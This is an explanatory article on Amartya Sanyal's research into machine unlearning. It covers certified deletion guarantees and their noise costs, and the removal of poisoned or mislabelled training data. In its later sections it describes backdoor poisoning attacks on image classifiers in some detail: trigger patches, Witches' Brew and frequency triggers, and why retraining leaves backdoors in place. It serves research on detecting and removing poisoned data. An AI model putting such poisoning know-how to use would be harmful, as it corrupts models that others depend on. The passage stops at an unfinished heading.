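# Amartya Sanyal on what machine unlearning can and cannot guarantee

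## What machine unlearning is, and where Sanyal's view of it can be found

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove the effect of chosen training data or knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Amartya Sanyal, an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Copenhagen, has co-written seven papers on it since 2022. The view in these papers is roughly that deletion can come with a mathematical proof if the developer knows exactly which examples to delete and the model and training method meet certain conditions. If someone has poisoned or mislabelled the training data and the developer has found only part of the damage, repair sometimes works, but no method is reliable. Removing dangerous knowledge from a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is not enough to make the model safe.

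### Why developers want it

Privacy law was the original motive for machine unlearning. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, gives people a right to have their personal data erased, known as the "right to be forgotten". In an ordinary database, the operator can delete a row. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* that erasure is harder with a neural network, because it memorises individual training examples along with general patterns. Even after a company deletes a record from its disks, an outsider can sometimes use the network to work out that the record was in the training data, or even extract it.

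The legal case for altering the model is less settled than many papers on unlearning assume. Marino and colleagues (2025), who want unlearning to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, point out that recent work casts doubt on the link between unlearning and the right to be forgotten.

Bad data is another reason for unlearning. Developers collect training data from millions of web pages, and some of it is wrong or planted. Before Sanyal turned to unlearning, his papers from 2020 and 2022 showed that a small amount of randomly mislabelled data can badly weaken a model's resistance to inputs designed to fool it. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) describes the situation a developer is likely to face. The model is already in use when the developer inspects a random sample of the training set, finds some manipulated examples, and has to assume that there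 are more in the rest. Discarding the model would waste the money spent on training and interrupt the service. Corrective unlearning is the attempt to undo the harm without discarding the model, starting from the fraction of the manipulated examples that the developer has found.

The newest motive for unlearning is safety. Language models pick up facts from their training text that could help someone attack computer systems or make chemical and biological weapons, and some researchers hope to remove them. The developer usually has no list of records to delete, because the knowledge is spread over many documents. Much of it is also dual-use, meaning that it has both beneficial and harmful uses. The developer wants to remove an ability rather than specific records, but both goals are called "unlearning". *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) argues that the literature uses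 the term for two distinct problems, and asks researchers to state precisely which one they are trying to solve.

A developer can always meet a plain deletion request by training the model again without the data. But training a large model takes a great deal of computing, and the requests do not arrive all at once. *Online Learning and Unlearning* (Hu, Schölkopf and Sanyal, 2025) considers models that developers update continually as new data comes in, with deletion requests arriving between updates. Retraining from scratch after each request would be impractical in that setting.

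### What counts as success

Suppose that a clinic's "model" is one number, the average stay of five patients who stayed 2, 3, 3, 4 and 18 days. The average is 6. The patient who stayed 18 days asks the clinic to delete the record. That record is the forget set, the examples that the clinic has to remove, and the other four records are the retain set. Deleting the row from the clinic's spreadsheet doesn't change the published average, and anyone who knows the other four stays can still use it to calculate the fifth. If the clinic had never held the record, the average would have been 3, so a successful deletion has to produce 3. Under this retraining standard, an unlearned model should be like one trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

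The clinic can remove a value from its average by subtracting 18 from the total of 30 and dividing by four. An example can't be subtracted from a neural network in this way, because training adjusts a very large number of weights in small steps. Each step starts from where the last one ended, so an early example has some effect on everything that follows. Training also involves chance, for instance in the starting weights and the order of the data, so two retraining runs on the same retain set give different models. Researchers therefore compare the range of models that unlearning could produce, and how likely each one is, with the range and likelihoods for retraining.

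If the two ranges coincide, the unlearning is exact. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, consider exact unlearning largely impractical at scale. Existing schemes either handle only simple models or lose accuracy by splitting the training data into portions so that a deletion affects only one. Most work therefore accepts an approximation, and the important difference is whether the approximation comes with a proof.

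Certified unlearning produces an output that is provably close, in a statistical sense, to the output of retraining on the retain set. A typical method first moves the model towards the retrained one, then adds random noise to mask the remaining difference. Suppose the clinic has a quick method that gives 3.2, where retraining would give exactly 3. If the clinic adds a random error of a day or two to whichever number it publishes, a reader who sees 3.9 can hardly tell which number it came from. The proof covers every test an outsider could run on the finished model, including tests nobody has invented yet. However, most of the proofs assume a much simpler training problem than that of deep networks, and only a handful of recent methods avoid this assumption.

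The idea of hiding a difference under noise comes from differential privacy, a guarantee that a training procedure's output hardly depends on any single example. A clinic using it would add enough noise to the average from the beginning to hide any one patient's stay. A later request to delete one record would need no further work, because the record had left almost no trace. The guarantee weakens as deletions add up. This protection sacrifices a lot of accuracy, because the noise has to be large enough for the worst case, such as a patient who stays a year, and for any group of patients the clinic might have had.

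In *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026) argue that certified unlearning does not need as much noise as differential privacy. Differential privacy has to protect every record, whatever the rest of the dataset looks like. Certified unlearning has to hide only what the developer removed, and because it compares two models that share the same retain set, less noise can be enough. Heinzler and colleagues acknowledge that, for the same reason, certified unlearning need not protect the people whose records stay in.

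Heuristic unlearning comes with no proof that the forget set's influence has been removed. One common method continues training on the retain set, hoping that this influence will fade. Another runs training in reverse on the forget set, so that the model gets worse on those examples. The developer judges the result by testing the finished model, so the conclusion depends on which tests are run. Goel and colleagues proved in 2022 that two simple neural networks can have almost the same weights and almost the same error on ordinary test data, yet differ greatly in fairness and in how easily an attacker can fool them, so a developer who checked only the weights and test error would miss these differences.

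More recent evidence suggests that the gap between the two families is wide in practice. Sarmasarkar and colleagues trained a model on the retain set plus a random half of a pool of candidate data batches, ran an unlearning method to remove that half, and then tried to guess from the finished model which batches had been used in training. They repeated this many times and converted the success rate into a lower limit on epsilon, the number in a certified guarantee that caps how much likelier any outcome can be under unlearning than under retraining, or the reverse. An epsilon of 0.1 allows a difference of about 11 per cent. An epsilon of 50 allows a 22-digit ratio, which rules out nothing of practical interest.

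The limits were very small for the certified methods but often exceeded 50 or 60 for the heuristic ones. The auditors had an unusual advantage because they knew the starting weights and the order of the data, and a small limit does not prove that a guarantee holds. Still, the heuristic methods in this audit plainly left a good deal of the deleted data's influence in place.

### Sanyal's career and the Villum grant

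Sanyal studied computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur and completed a doctorate at Oxford under Varun Kanade and Philip Torr. Sanyal then held postdoctoral posts at ETH Zurich, with Fanny Yang, and at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, with Bernhard Schölkopf. The Pioneer Centre for AI, a Danish research centre, lists Sanyal as an assistant professor in the machine learning section of Copenhagen's computer science department. Sanyal's group there, Foundations of Responsible Machine Learning (FoRML), works on privacy, robustness and learning theory.

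Unlearning is now a funded part of that programme. Villum Fonden's *Continually learning and unlearning with privacy* (2024) describes a grant of 6,998,885 Danish kroner to Sanyal under the foundation's Young Investigator programme. The grant is to fund two doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher over five years to study how a model can keep learning from new data and unlearning old data, with privacy safeguards and without losing performance.

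### The papers, and whose view they express

The seven papers, in order of date:

- 2022: Goel and colleagues devised a harder test for heuristic unlearning, in which the tester deliberately swaps labels between two classes and checks whether the confusion goes away. Sanyal is third of six authors.
- February 2024: Goel and colleagues defined corrective unlearning and found that retraining can fail at it, because the bad examples that nobody has found are still in the retain set. Sanyal is last of five.
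- November 2024: Wei, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Provable unlearning in topic modeling and downstream tasks*, proved deletion guarantees for topic models, simple language models that ignore word order. Sanyal is last of four. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025.
- November 2024: Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Delta-Influence*, traced a model's wrong predictions back to the poisoned training examples responsible for them, so that a developer could unlearn those examples. Sanyal is last of five.
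- January 2025: a preprint on open problems in machine unlearning for AI safety set out why removing dangerous knowledge cannot carry the whole burden of safety. Sanyal is one of 19 authors.
- May 2025: Hu and colleagues gave two methods, both with proofs, for deleting data from a model that keeps learning. Sanyal is last of three.
- March 2026: Heinzler and colleagues introduced retain sensitivity, the most that adding a few examples to a fixed retain set can change the output, and used it to reduce the noise that a certificate needs. Sanyal is last of three and one of two corresponding authors.

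FoRML's *Publications* includes all the entries from 2024 and 2025. In its news up to May 2026, the group announced no later paper on unlearning, but it did announce that a workshop on differential privacy had accepted the paper on retain sensitivity.

Sanyal does not seem to have given a talk or interview about unlearning as a whole. The talks Sanyal lists, at MIT, the University of Michigan and the CISPA research centre in Germany, were about fairness and privacy. That leaves the seven papers, all of which have co-authors, as sources for Sanyal's view.

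Author order helps a little in identifying Sanyal's own views. In machine learning the last place usually goes to the senior researcher who guided the work, and Sanyal has it in five of the seven papers. The 2026 paper is probably the closest to Sanyal's own position, since all three authors work in Copenhagen and the Villum grant helped pay for it. The topic-model paper is harder to judge because the other three authors are at Princeton and one of them, Sanjeev Arora, is also a senior researcher, so the last place may not mean much. Even so, Sanyal has worked on provable deletion in three papers with three different sets of co-authors, so it seems to be a settled interest.

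Sanyal's interest in corrupted data is also well documented, from the 2022 paper through the two 2024 papers on manipulated data. Sanyal announced the first of those two as being about "machine unlearning beyond privacy concerns".

The safety argument is much harder to attribute to Sanyal. Fazl Barez conceived and led the January 2025 preprint and wrote most of it, and Tingchen Fu and Ameya Prabhu contributed substantially to particular sections. Sanyal is not among the several others credited with feedback in that version's contribution statement, and is not in either of the two rows of authors marked as main contributors. Co-authoring a paper presumably means accepting its conclusions, so it is reasonable to think that Sanyal agrees that unlearning is not enough for safety. Nothing indicates how much of the reasoning is Sanyal's, and the same argument does not appear in any of the other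 six papers.

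## What a proof of deletion covers, and what it costs

Sanyal's papers on provable deletion define how close an unlearned model must be to a retrained one. They use either the definition Ayush Sekhari and colleagues gave in 2021 or a close variant of it.

### The definition

Suppose a developer trains a model on a dataset S and then has to delete the forget set U, which leaves the retain set R. The developer's method satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every dataset, every forget set up to an agreed size and every collection W of possible models,

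Pr[Ā(U, A(S), T(S)) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Ā(∅, A(R), T(R)) ∈ W] + δ,

and if the inequality also holds with the two probabilities swapped.

- A is the training algorithm. A(S) is the model trained on everything, and A(R) is the model retrained from scratch on the retain set.
- Ā is the unlearning algorithm. It takes a forget set, a trained model and some side information, and produces a new model.
- T(S) is the side information, meaning whatever the developer has kept from training. It can be a handful of statistics or the whole dataset.
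- ∅ is an empty deletion request.
- W stands for any property that an outsider might test, such as "the model recognises this face".
- ε is the cap on the ratio of the two probabilities that the audit tried to estimate. At ε = 0.5 the ratio can be at most about 1.65, apart from the allowance δ.
- δ is a small extra allowance, for instance one in 100,000.

It looks redundant to run Ā on the retrained model with nothing to delete, but this step gives the retrained model the same kind of noise as the unlearned one. Without it, a training algorithm that involves no chance would always give one fixed model, and no noisy output could match that. The definition also has a loophole. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, note that an unlearning algorithm can satisfy such a definition by ignoring its inputs and producing the same random output every time.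 A certificate is therefore worth little without a separate guarantee that the model still works. (This paper came out in October 2026 and is Sanyal's eighth on unlearning, after the seven listed above.)

The definition also assumes a very well-informed attacker. Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025) point out in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* that this attacker may know every record in R and can run the developer's own algorithms on it, so only the records in U are left to learn about.

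### How much noise a certificate needs

Methods that meet the definition are either active, moving the model towards the retrained one before adding noise, or passive, adding noise to the trained model as it is. Both need a rule for how much noise to add, which researchers have mostly borrowed from differential privacy.

One good reason to borrow the definition from differential privacy is that a differentially private model already meets it for any single record, with no further work. Heinzler and colleagues also cite Yiyang Huang and Clément Canonne's result that an unlearning algorithm without side information cannot fundamentally improve on differential privacy in the worst case.

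The borrowed rule sets the noise by global sensitivity. For a calculation f and deletions of up to m records, this is the largest possible difference between f(S) and f(S′), where S and S′ can be any two datasets that differ in at most m records. Since unlearning has to hide only what the developer removed, Heinzler and colleagues replace global sensitivity with retain sensitivity, provided that the developer still has the retain set:

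RS(R) = the largest value of ‖f(R ∪ Z) − f(R)‖ over all sets Z of at most m records.

Here R stays fixed and only the added records vary. For an active method, f includes the step that moves the model towards the retrained one. Heinzler and colleagues prove that Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation

σ = (RS/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

is enough for (ε, δ)-unlearning when ε and δ are both below 1.

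Suppose values can lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and the retain set is 40, 45, 48, 50, 53, 55 and 60, with a median of 50. Adding one high value moves the median to 51.5, halfway between 50 and 53, and adding one low value moves it to 49, so the retain sensitivity is 1.5. The global sensitivity is 50, because adding another 100 to a dataset such as four 0s and three 100s moves the median from 0 to 50. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives a noise standard deviation of about 14.5 for retain sensitivity and 484 for global sensitivity.

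A standard deviation of 14.5 is still large for such a small dataset. The published median would fall outside the range of the retained values, 40 to 60, about half the time. The advantage grows with the size of the dataset, because the values around the median get closer together while the global sensitivity stays at 50. With 7,000 values spread evenly from 0 to 100, the same formula gives noise of about 0.07.

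The proof is short. Once the deletion request arrives, the developer knows R and can compute σ from it. Someone who retrains on R gets the same σ, so the two outputs follow bell curves of equal width, with centres at most RS apart. A standard result from differential privacy gives the width that makes the outputs hard to tell apart.

The same rule would break differential privacy, which compares two different datasets with no fixed retain set in common. For example, the datasets {50, 50} and {50, 50, 60} both have a median of 50. Adding one value to the first can't change its median, so its retain sensitivity is 0 and the rule adds no noise. Adding 100 to the second moves its median to 55, so the rule does add noise. Anyone who sees exactly 50 can therefore conclude that the 60 was absent. In an unlearning request to delete the 60, both sides of the comparison start from the retain set {50,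 50} and use the same noise, so the noise doesn't reveal whether the 60 was ever there.

The noise still has to be large enough for the worst record that someone might have deleted, even if the actual record had little effect on the model. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) instead fits the noise to the record being deleted. Heinzler and colleagues consider the resulting guarantee weaker than the standard one because its terms can vary with the forget set.

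### Gains on real data

How much the new rule helps depends on the data. Heinzler and colleagues tested it on the total weight of the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight. Global sensitivity is calculated as if a deletion could involve a link of the maximum weight. Retain sensitivity is based on the heaviest links that a new one could replace. On a network of migration flows, where a few extreme values inflate the maximum, retain sensitivity was orders of magnitude smaller than global sensitivity. On a Bitcoin network the two were almost equal, so the rule made almost no difference.

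For principal component analysis, which summarises data by the few directions in which it varies most, a proved bound shows the gain. One record can change the result drastically if the data varies almost equally in two directions. Global sensitivity covers every possible dataset, including those with such near-ties, whereas the retain-sensitivity bound depends on how much the variation differs between directions in R.

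Developers often train models with a penalty on large weights. The penalty's strength, λ, also guarantees a minimum curvature of the loss, the error that training minimises. The more curved the loss, the less a deletion changes the best model. The global bound uses only the guaranteed λ, so the noise grows very large when λ is small, as it often is after tuning for accuracy. The retain bound uses the actual curvature of the loss on the retained data. One active method makes a single correction step before adding noise. Its bound on sensitivity falls with the cube of the curvature, so ten times the curvature means a thousandth of the noise.

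Heinzler and colleagues tried this with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on images of handwritten digits, each compressed to between 15 and 50 numbers. With a small λ and the same certificate, the classifier was close to guessing when global sensitivity set the noise, but nearly as accurate as a retrained one when retain sensitivity set it. This is a real gain, though the model is far simpler than a modern neural network.

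### Topic models before and after fine-tuning

Wei and colleagues ask how many documents a developer can delete before performance suffers, a number they call the deletion capacity. A topic model represents each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word frequencies. To delete documents, their algorithm subtracts the documents' contribution from a table of word co-occurrences, corrects the model with one step per word in the vocabulary, and adds noise. The side information the algorithm needs doesn't grow with the number of training documents.

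For the base model, the capacity is at least proportional to m/(r²√(nr)), where m is the number of training documents, r the number of topics and n the vocabulary size. With 100 topics and 10,000 words, that is one document in ten million, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The formula is more useful for showing how capacity scales than for predicting its actual value.

Fine-tuning raises the capacity to mq/(r√(nr)), an improvement by a factor of qr. Here q is roughly the frequency of the rarest topic that the task uses, and it lies between 1/r and 1. The capacity rises because deletions do the most damage to rare topics, which the model learned from few documents, and the task may not use those topics. A classifier that separates sport from politics doesn't, so errors there do no harm and the method needs less noise. If the rarest topic that the task uses makes up a fifth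 of the text and there are 100 topics, the developer can delete about 20 times as many documents.

The larger capacity holds only if the developer does not release the base model separately. The method changes only the small classifier on top, so the base model still contains the influence of the deleted documents. If the developer releases both parts, the base model needs unlearning too, and the advantage disappears. Wei and colleagues consider separate release unrealistic for topic models. The condition would be harder to meet for language models, whose developers often publish the base model for others to adapt.

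### Models that keep learning

In the continually updated models that Hu and colleagues study, each new data point triggers one training step. Their passive method adds noise only when a deletion request arrives, in proportion to γ^t, where t is the number of steps since the model learned the point and γ measures how much each later step pulls two slightly different models together. If γ is 0.82, the method adds about a fiftieth as much noise after 20 steps as it would have added immediately after the model learned the point.

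This works only if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. If the loss is merely convex, which allows flat stretches, γ is 1 and waiting doesn't help.

Hu and colleagues judge accuracy by regret, the total extra loss compared with the best fixed model in hindsight. For strongly convex losses, the regret of their unlearning method after T steps and k deletions grows like log T + k²d, where d is the number of parameters. The differentially private route gives dk(log T)^2.5/ε. Only in the differentially private bound does d multiply a term that grows with T. They caution that the comparison is approximate because the two routes use different definitions of privacy. Their active method moves the model towards one trained without the deleted point, which can reduce the noise but takes more computing.

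### Deep networks

Most proofs assume a simpler training problem, one with a convex loss. (The topic-model theorem instead assumes that every topic has at least one word found in no other topic.) The loss of a deep network has many valleys, and two almost identical datasets can lead training into different ones, which makes it hard to prove that deleting a few examples makes only a small difference.

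A proof may be correct and still not apply to the model in use. Sarmasarkar and colleagues included in their audit a method with a proof for convex losses, but they ran it on a neural network. If the guarantee held, two unlearned models with the same retain set would both be close to the same retrained model, and therefore to each other, so an auditor shouldn't be able to tell which batches each one forgot. Heinzler and colleagues, who cite the audit, reason similarly. The auditors could tell, and concluded that ε was at least 142.5 on a standard set of images, a worse result than they got for any method without a proof.

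A clean audit is much weaker evidence than a failed one. For one certified method, the audit's lower limit on ε was near zero even when the auditors had set the nominal ε to 100,000, a value that guarantees nothing useful. The audit can expose a false certificate, but for deep networks it can't yet distinguish a strong certificate from a useless one.

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) introduced that certified method, which requires no assumption about the loss. The developer continues training on the retain set, limits the size of the model or of each update, and adds noise at every step. Because none of these steps uses the forget set, each one can only make its remaining influence harder to detect. Once the model meets the proof's target, the developer trains normally to recover accuracy.

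Koloskova and colleagues tested the method at ε = 1 on networks of about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters, deleting a random tenth of the data. On small colour images, one version reached 40 per cent accuracy after 10 passes through the data and 50 per cent after 23, while retraining took 18 and 30. They also tried a larger network whose main part was pretrained on public data, so only the last few layers needed unlearning. On a task with 100 classes, their method reached 60 per cent accuracy in 32 passes, against 34 for retraining. Differentially private training never got above 20 per cent, even with a much looser ε of 50. The last result supports Heinzler and colleagues' case against borrowing the noise from differential privacy, but saving two passes out of 34 is a weak argument against retraining. Koloskova and colleagues expect the method to become harder to use as the number of parameters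 grows.

In *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compute a correction for each example during training that approximates the effect of leaving it out. Deleting the example later means adding its correction to the model, which takes milliseconds, and the guarantee extends to non-convex losses. But each correction is as large as the model, so a model with a billion parameters trained on a million examples would require storing a quadrillion numbers.

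The survey *SoK* (2026) still describes non-convexity as a key barrier and noisy fine-tuning as the typical workaround. Benarroch and colleagues have a full certificate for noisy training only for ridge regression, a form of linear regression. They call the behaviour of non-linear training the main obstacle to extending their approach to deep models. Nobody in this literature has shown a useful certificate for a large language model.

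### Keeping the data in order to delete it

Retain sensitivity requires the developer to have the whole retain set when the deletion request arrives. Radić and colleagues examine what happens if the developer has only the model and the examples to forget. Suppose a clinic has kept only a median of 50 and must delete a record of 50. If the three records were 0, 50 and 50, the new median should be 25. If they were 50, 50 and 100, it should be 75. The clinic sees the same inputs in both cases, so it has to give the same answer, and no precise answer can be right for both.

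Radić and colleagues derive lower limits on ε from this. The strongest is for the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible gap. Without the retain set, no method that keeps the classifier useful can guarantee any fixed ε for all datasets, even for deleting a single example. With the retain set, Heinzler and colleagues found that the same kind of classifier needs much less noise than global sensitivity suggests, provided that the remaining data already determine the gap.

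A developer could avoid keeping the training data by storing more information in the model. Radić and colleagues prove that this can require a lot of memorisation. For example, a simple learner that finds the cut-off between two classes on a line normally keeps just one boundary point. To handle any m deletions later, the model must store on the order of m times as much information about its training data. This is awkward for privacy, since supporting deletion requests means storing more information about people in the model.

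Lu and colleagues think the definition itself is too strict. One of them, Sekhari, co-wrote the original version. They argue that an attacker can't steal records that the system never stored. Their alternative compares the unlearned model with one trained on a smaller, representative part of the data, so deleting anything outside that part requires no work. However, the unlearned model may differ considerably from one retrained on all the remaining data.

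Even a developer who has kept all the data may not save much work, because Heinzler and colleagues leave open how to calculate retain sensitivity efficiently. If the calculation takes about as much computation as retraining, the developer might as well retrain.

### Leaks and knowledge that a certificate allows

A certificate covers only the model after deletion, so it doesn't protect against someone who kept an earlier copy. Anyone who saw the clinic's average before the deletion (6 days for five patients) and after it (3 days for four) can subtract the new total of 12 days from the old total of 30 and recover the deleted stay of 18 days. Heinzler and colleagues warn that comparing models in this way can also expose people whose records stay in the retain set. Hu and colleagues' guarantee likewise applies only to outputs after the deletion.

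If a model was trained with differential privacy from the start, the developer can meet a deletion request without releasing a second version. If the retain sensitivity is a tenth of the global sensitivity, for example, the noise already in the model covers the deletion of five records at half the original ε, whereas the usual group privacy argument would give five times the original ε.

The definition also requires, rather than just permits, a certified model to keep what the retain set teaches. This is an inference from the inequality, not a theorem in these papers. Suppose the retain set still contains documents that teach some fact, and that a model retrained on it, with the same noise, would learn the fact 99 per cent of the time. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the unlearned model can lack the fact at most about 1.65 per cent of the time. The same reasoning applies to the effects of poisoned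 examples that nobody has found, and to dangerous abilities that a model can assemble from harmless documents.

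## Poisoned and mislabelled data: why retraining can fail

Developers still depend on heuristic unlearning for most deep networks. Sanyal's first paper on the subject, from 2022, aimed to test such methods more strictly.

### The Interclass Confusion test

Researchers had mostly tested heuristic unlearning methods by deleting either a random sample of the training data or a whole class. The model learns little from a random sample that it doesn't also learn from the remaining data, so the tester doesn't know what trace to look for afterwards. With a whole class, a method can pass the test by retraining only the last layer of the network.

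Goel and colleagues instead planted a fault that only the forget set could cause. Their Interclass Confusion test has four steps:

1. Take equal numbers of training images from two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and swap their labels.
2. Train a model on the whole dataset, including the swapped images.
3. Run the unlearning method with the swapped images as the forget set.
4. Count how often the resulting model still takes cats for dogs or dogs for cats.

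The count on the swapped images measures what the model memorised, and the count on images it never saw in training measures how far the confusion has spread. Every cat and dog in the retain set has the right label, so if the unlearned model confuses cats and dogs much more often than a retrained one, it has kept something from the forget set.

The main experiments used two standard sets of small images, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred). Goel and colleagues applied unlearning to the last 1, 10 or 50 layers of a 110-layer network, either retraining those layers from scratch or continuing to train them on the retain set. Only the new test consistently showed more forgetting as they treated more layers. Retraining the last layer alone left most of the confusion in place, which is evidence against the published methods that change only that layer. Continued training removed about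 as much confusion as retraining the same layers and took half the time. Both methods worked better if the original training had included measures against memorisation, such as stopping early.

Some earlier methods did badly even at the easier task of forgetting a whole class. One took 142 seconds, compared with 10 for retraining from scratch, and the model still assigned about 95 per cent of the deleted images to that class. Two others left the model little better than random guessing.

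The test also shows why erasing information may not be enough. Suppose half the cats are labelled "dog" and half the dogs are labelled "cat". The labels then carry no information about how cats and dogs differ, so the model can do no better than guess on new pictures. A model retrained on the correctly labelled half would learn the difference. To match it, an unlearning method has to teach the original model a difference it never learned, which is hard to do without the retain set.

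Passing the test doesn't prove that the data is gone. Goel and colleagues call it a necessary condition and don't specify what score should count as a pass.

### When the developer has found only part of the damage

Unlike the tester in 2022, who knew every swapped image, a developer who discovers bad data in a real training set does not have a list of every bad example. In 2024, Goel and colleagues argued that this makes corrective unlearning a different problem from privacy unlearning, with its own goal, standard and constraints.

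The goal here is to remove wrong data, whereas a privacy request usually concerns data that is accurate but sensitive. Deleting accurate data tends to make the model somewhat less accurate, but removing wrong data should improve it. A few privacy methods also deliberately push the model towards random answers on the forget set, which doesn't help a developer who wants correct ones.

The usual standard of retraining fails here because the retain set still contains poisoned data. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain mark, called the trigger. The developer finds 350 of them, or 70 per cent, and retrains without them. The other 150 make up only about 0.3 per cent of the remaining 49,650 images, but the new model learns the backdoor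 from them again, even though the retraining counts as a perfect deletion under the usual standard.

The constraints are looser than in unlearning for privacy, because nobody needs to hide the manipulated examples. The developer does not need the noise that privacy proofs require, and can keep the examples already found and use them to look for more.

Goel and colleagues therefore replace closeness to a retrained model with two measures of accuracy:

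corrected accuracy = Pr[M(x) = y, given that x is in D]

retain accuracy = Pr[M(x) = y, given that x is not in D]

Here M is the unlearned model, x is an input, y is its correct label and D is the affected domain, the set of inputs on which the bad data does harm. For a backdoor, D is all images with the trigger. For swapped cat and dog labels, it is all images of cats and dogs. The best available result comes from a model retrained without any of the manipulated data. One way to compare methods is by the fraction of manipulated data that must be identified before corrected accuracy reaches, say, 90 per cent of that result.

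Researchers can calculate corrected accuracy because they corrupted the data themselves. A developer may not know the correct labels, or even what D is, which makes it hard to choose a method's settings. Goel and colleagues chose their settings by averaging ordinary accuracy with the share of found examples on which the model had changed its answer.

### What the 2024 experiments found

Goel and colleagues poisoned 1 per cent of the training data. In each poisoned image, they turned 0.3 per cent of the pixels white near the bottom right corner, about three pixels in a CIFAR image, and changed the label to a fixed class. For mislabelled data, they reused the Interclass Confusion test. They then gave five unlearning methods between 10 and 100 per cent of the manipulated examples, in steps of 10.

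| Method | How it works | Poison, partly found | Swapped labels, partly found | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Starts again on the retain set | No gain below 80% found | Improves steadily as more are found | 50 |
| Continued training | Trains the existing model further on the retain set | Poor | Better than SCRUB | 11 |
| SCRUB | Alternates between moving away from the old answers on the forget set and preserving them elsewhere | Poor, but better than continued training | Worse than continued training | 17 |
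| Bad Teacher | Imitates an untrained network on the forget set | Poor | Poor | 33 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | Shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set | Works with 10% found | No gain | 2 |

Retraining failed to remove the poison's effect whenever less than 80 per cent of the poisoned data had been identified. The trend was similar when only 0.2 per cent of the data was poisoned, which is 100 images in CIFAR-10, so the 150 poisoned images left over in the example above are more than enough for the poison to work.

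Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which Jack Foster and colleagues devised, was the exception. It compares how strongly each weight affects the model's error on the forget set and on the retain set, and shrinks the weight if the ratio is above a threshold. With 50 of the 500 poisoned images, SSD restored corrected accuracy on CIFAR-10, but retain accuracy fell by an average of 8.9 percentage points, from 90.5%. On CIFAR-100, retain accuracy fell by 3.3 points. The results also depended heavily on the method's settings, which Goel and colleagues tuned extensively.

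They suggest that SSD removes poison because the backdoor is stored in a few weights. The trigger is one simple feature tied to one wrong answer, and a small sample of poisoned images is enough to show which weights make the link. Confusion between cats and dogs is spread across many weights, so SSD has no small group to shrink. The ratios fit this explanation, since a few weights had ratios as high as 800 for the poison, but none reached 200 for the swapped labels.

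On PCam, a set of lymph-node scans that a model classifies as showing cancer or not, the poison results were much the same, except that SCRUB also did well with few examples. There are only two classes, so moving the model away from the wrong answer leads it to the right one. SCRUB's success is therefore unlikely to carry over to tasks with more classes.

More computing power would not fix retraining in the 350-of-500 case, because the developer doesn't know which of the remaining images are bad. Goel and colleagues therefore describe corrective unlearning as a statistical problem as well as a computational one. The developer could train a detector on the bad examples already found, but its success would depend on how many there are, how many numbers describe each one and how complicated the difference between good and bad examples is. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the developer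 in these experiments has at most 500 examples of a poison, which attackers generally try to make hard to see. Known limits from learning theory suggest that detecting the remaining bad images may be impossible under such conditions.

The experimental conditions were in some respects easy for the methods. The identified examples were a random sample of the bad ones, with no clean images wrongly included, and the attacker had not designed the poison to resist unlearning. Retraining failed even under these conditions, which makes its failure more convincing than SSD's success.

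### Tracing poison from a single mistake

Another way to complete the list is to start from the harm. Li and colleagues assume that someone has noticed one wrong prediction, for instance a stop sign that the model reads as a speed-limit sign. Their method, Delta-Influence, looks for the training examples responsible. It builds on influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a given prediction. Used directly, these scores often miss the poison or flag too much clean data, so Delta-Influence looks at how they change:

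change for example i = influence of i on the altered test image − influence of i on the original

The method alters the test image by giving it a random label and blurring, rotating or recolouring it. This breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, so the scores of the poisoned examples fall. The scores of clean examples show no consistent trend, but some also fall after a single alteration. The method therefore tries several alterations and flags an example only if its score drops past a threshold in nearly all of them. The developer then unlearns the flagged examples, for instance by retraining without them.

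Li and colleagues tested this against three attacks, each on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. After retraining, the attack succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time in all six cases. The best competing detectors achieved this in three cases.

This is consistent with the 2024 finding about retraining, because Delta-Influence found 99 per cent of the poisoned images for a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, leaving very little to bring the backdoor back. But only 17.6 per cent of the images it flagged were poisoned. With 500 poisoned images, roughly 2,300 clean ones would be discarded too, nearly 5 per cent of the dataset. The model remained accurate after retraining or continued training on what was left, whereas SSD and SCRUB reduced its accuracy much more.

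The attacks differed in how much of the poisoned data the developer had to remove to stop them. The frequency trigger, a faint pattern across the whole image, was the hardest to stop because it survives unless the developer removes nearly every poisoned example. Li and colleagues recommend it as a tougher benchmark than the patch.

Witches' Brew, an attack that makes tiny changes to training images and leaves their labels correct, was easier to stop than Li and colleagues expected. On CIFAR-10, Delta-Influence found only 19.4 per cent of the poisoned images, yet removing the images it flagged ended the attack. When the researchers removed the other 80.6 per cent instead, the attack still succeeded every time. The share of poisoned images found can therefore be a poor guide to progress, since a few of them may cause all the harm.

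Starting from a known poisoned training image was less reliable than starting from a wrong prediction. For Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, the method found only 8.4 per cent of the poison when it started from such an image, and the attack still worked every time. The method therefore depends on someone noticing a harmful prediction, which may not happen until an attacker uses the backdoor.

### When every poisoned example is known

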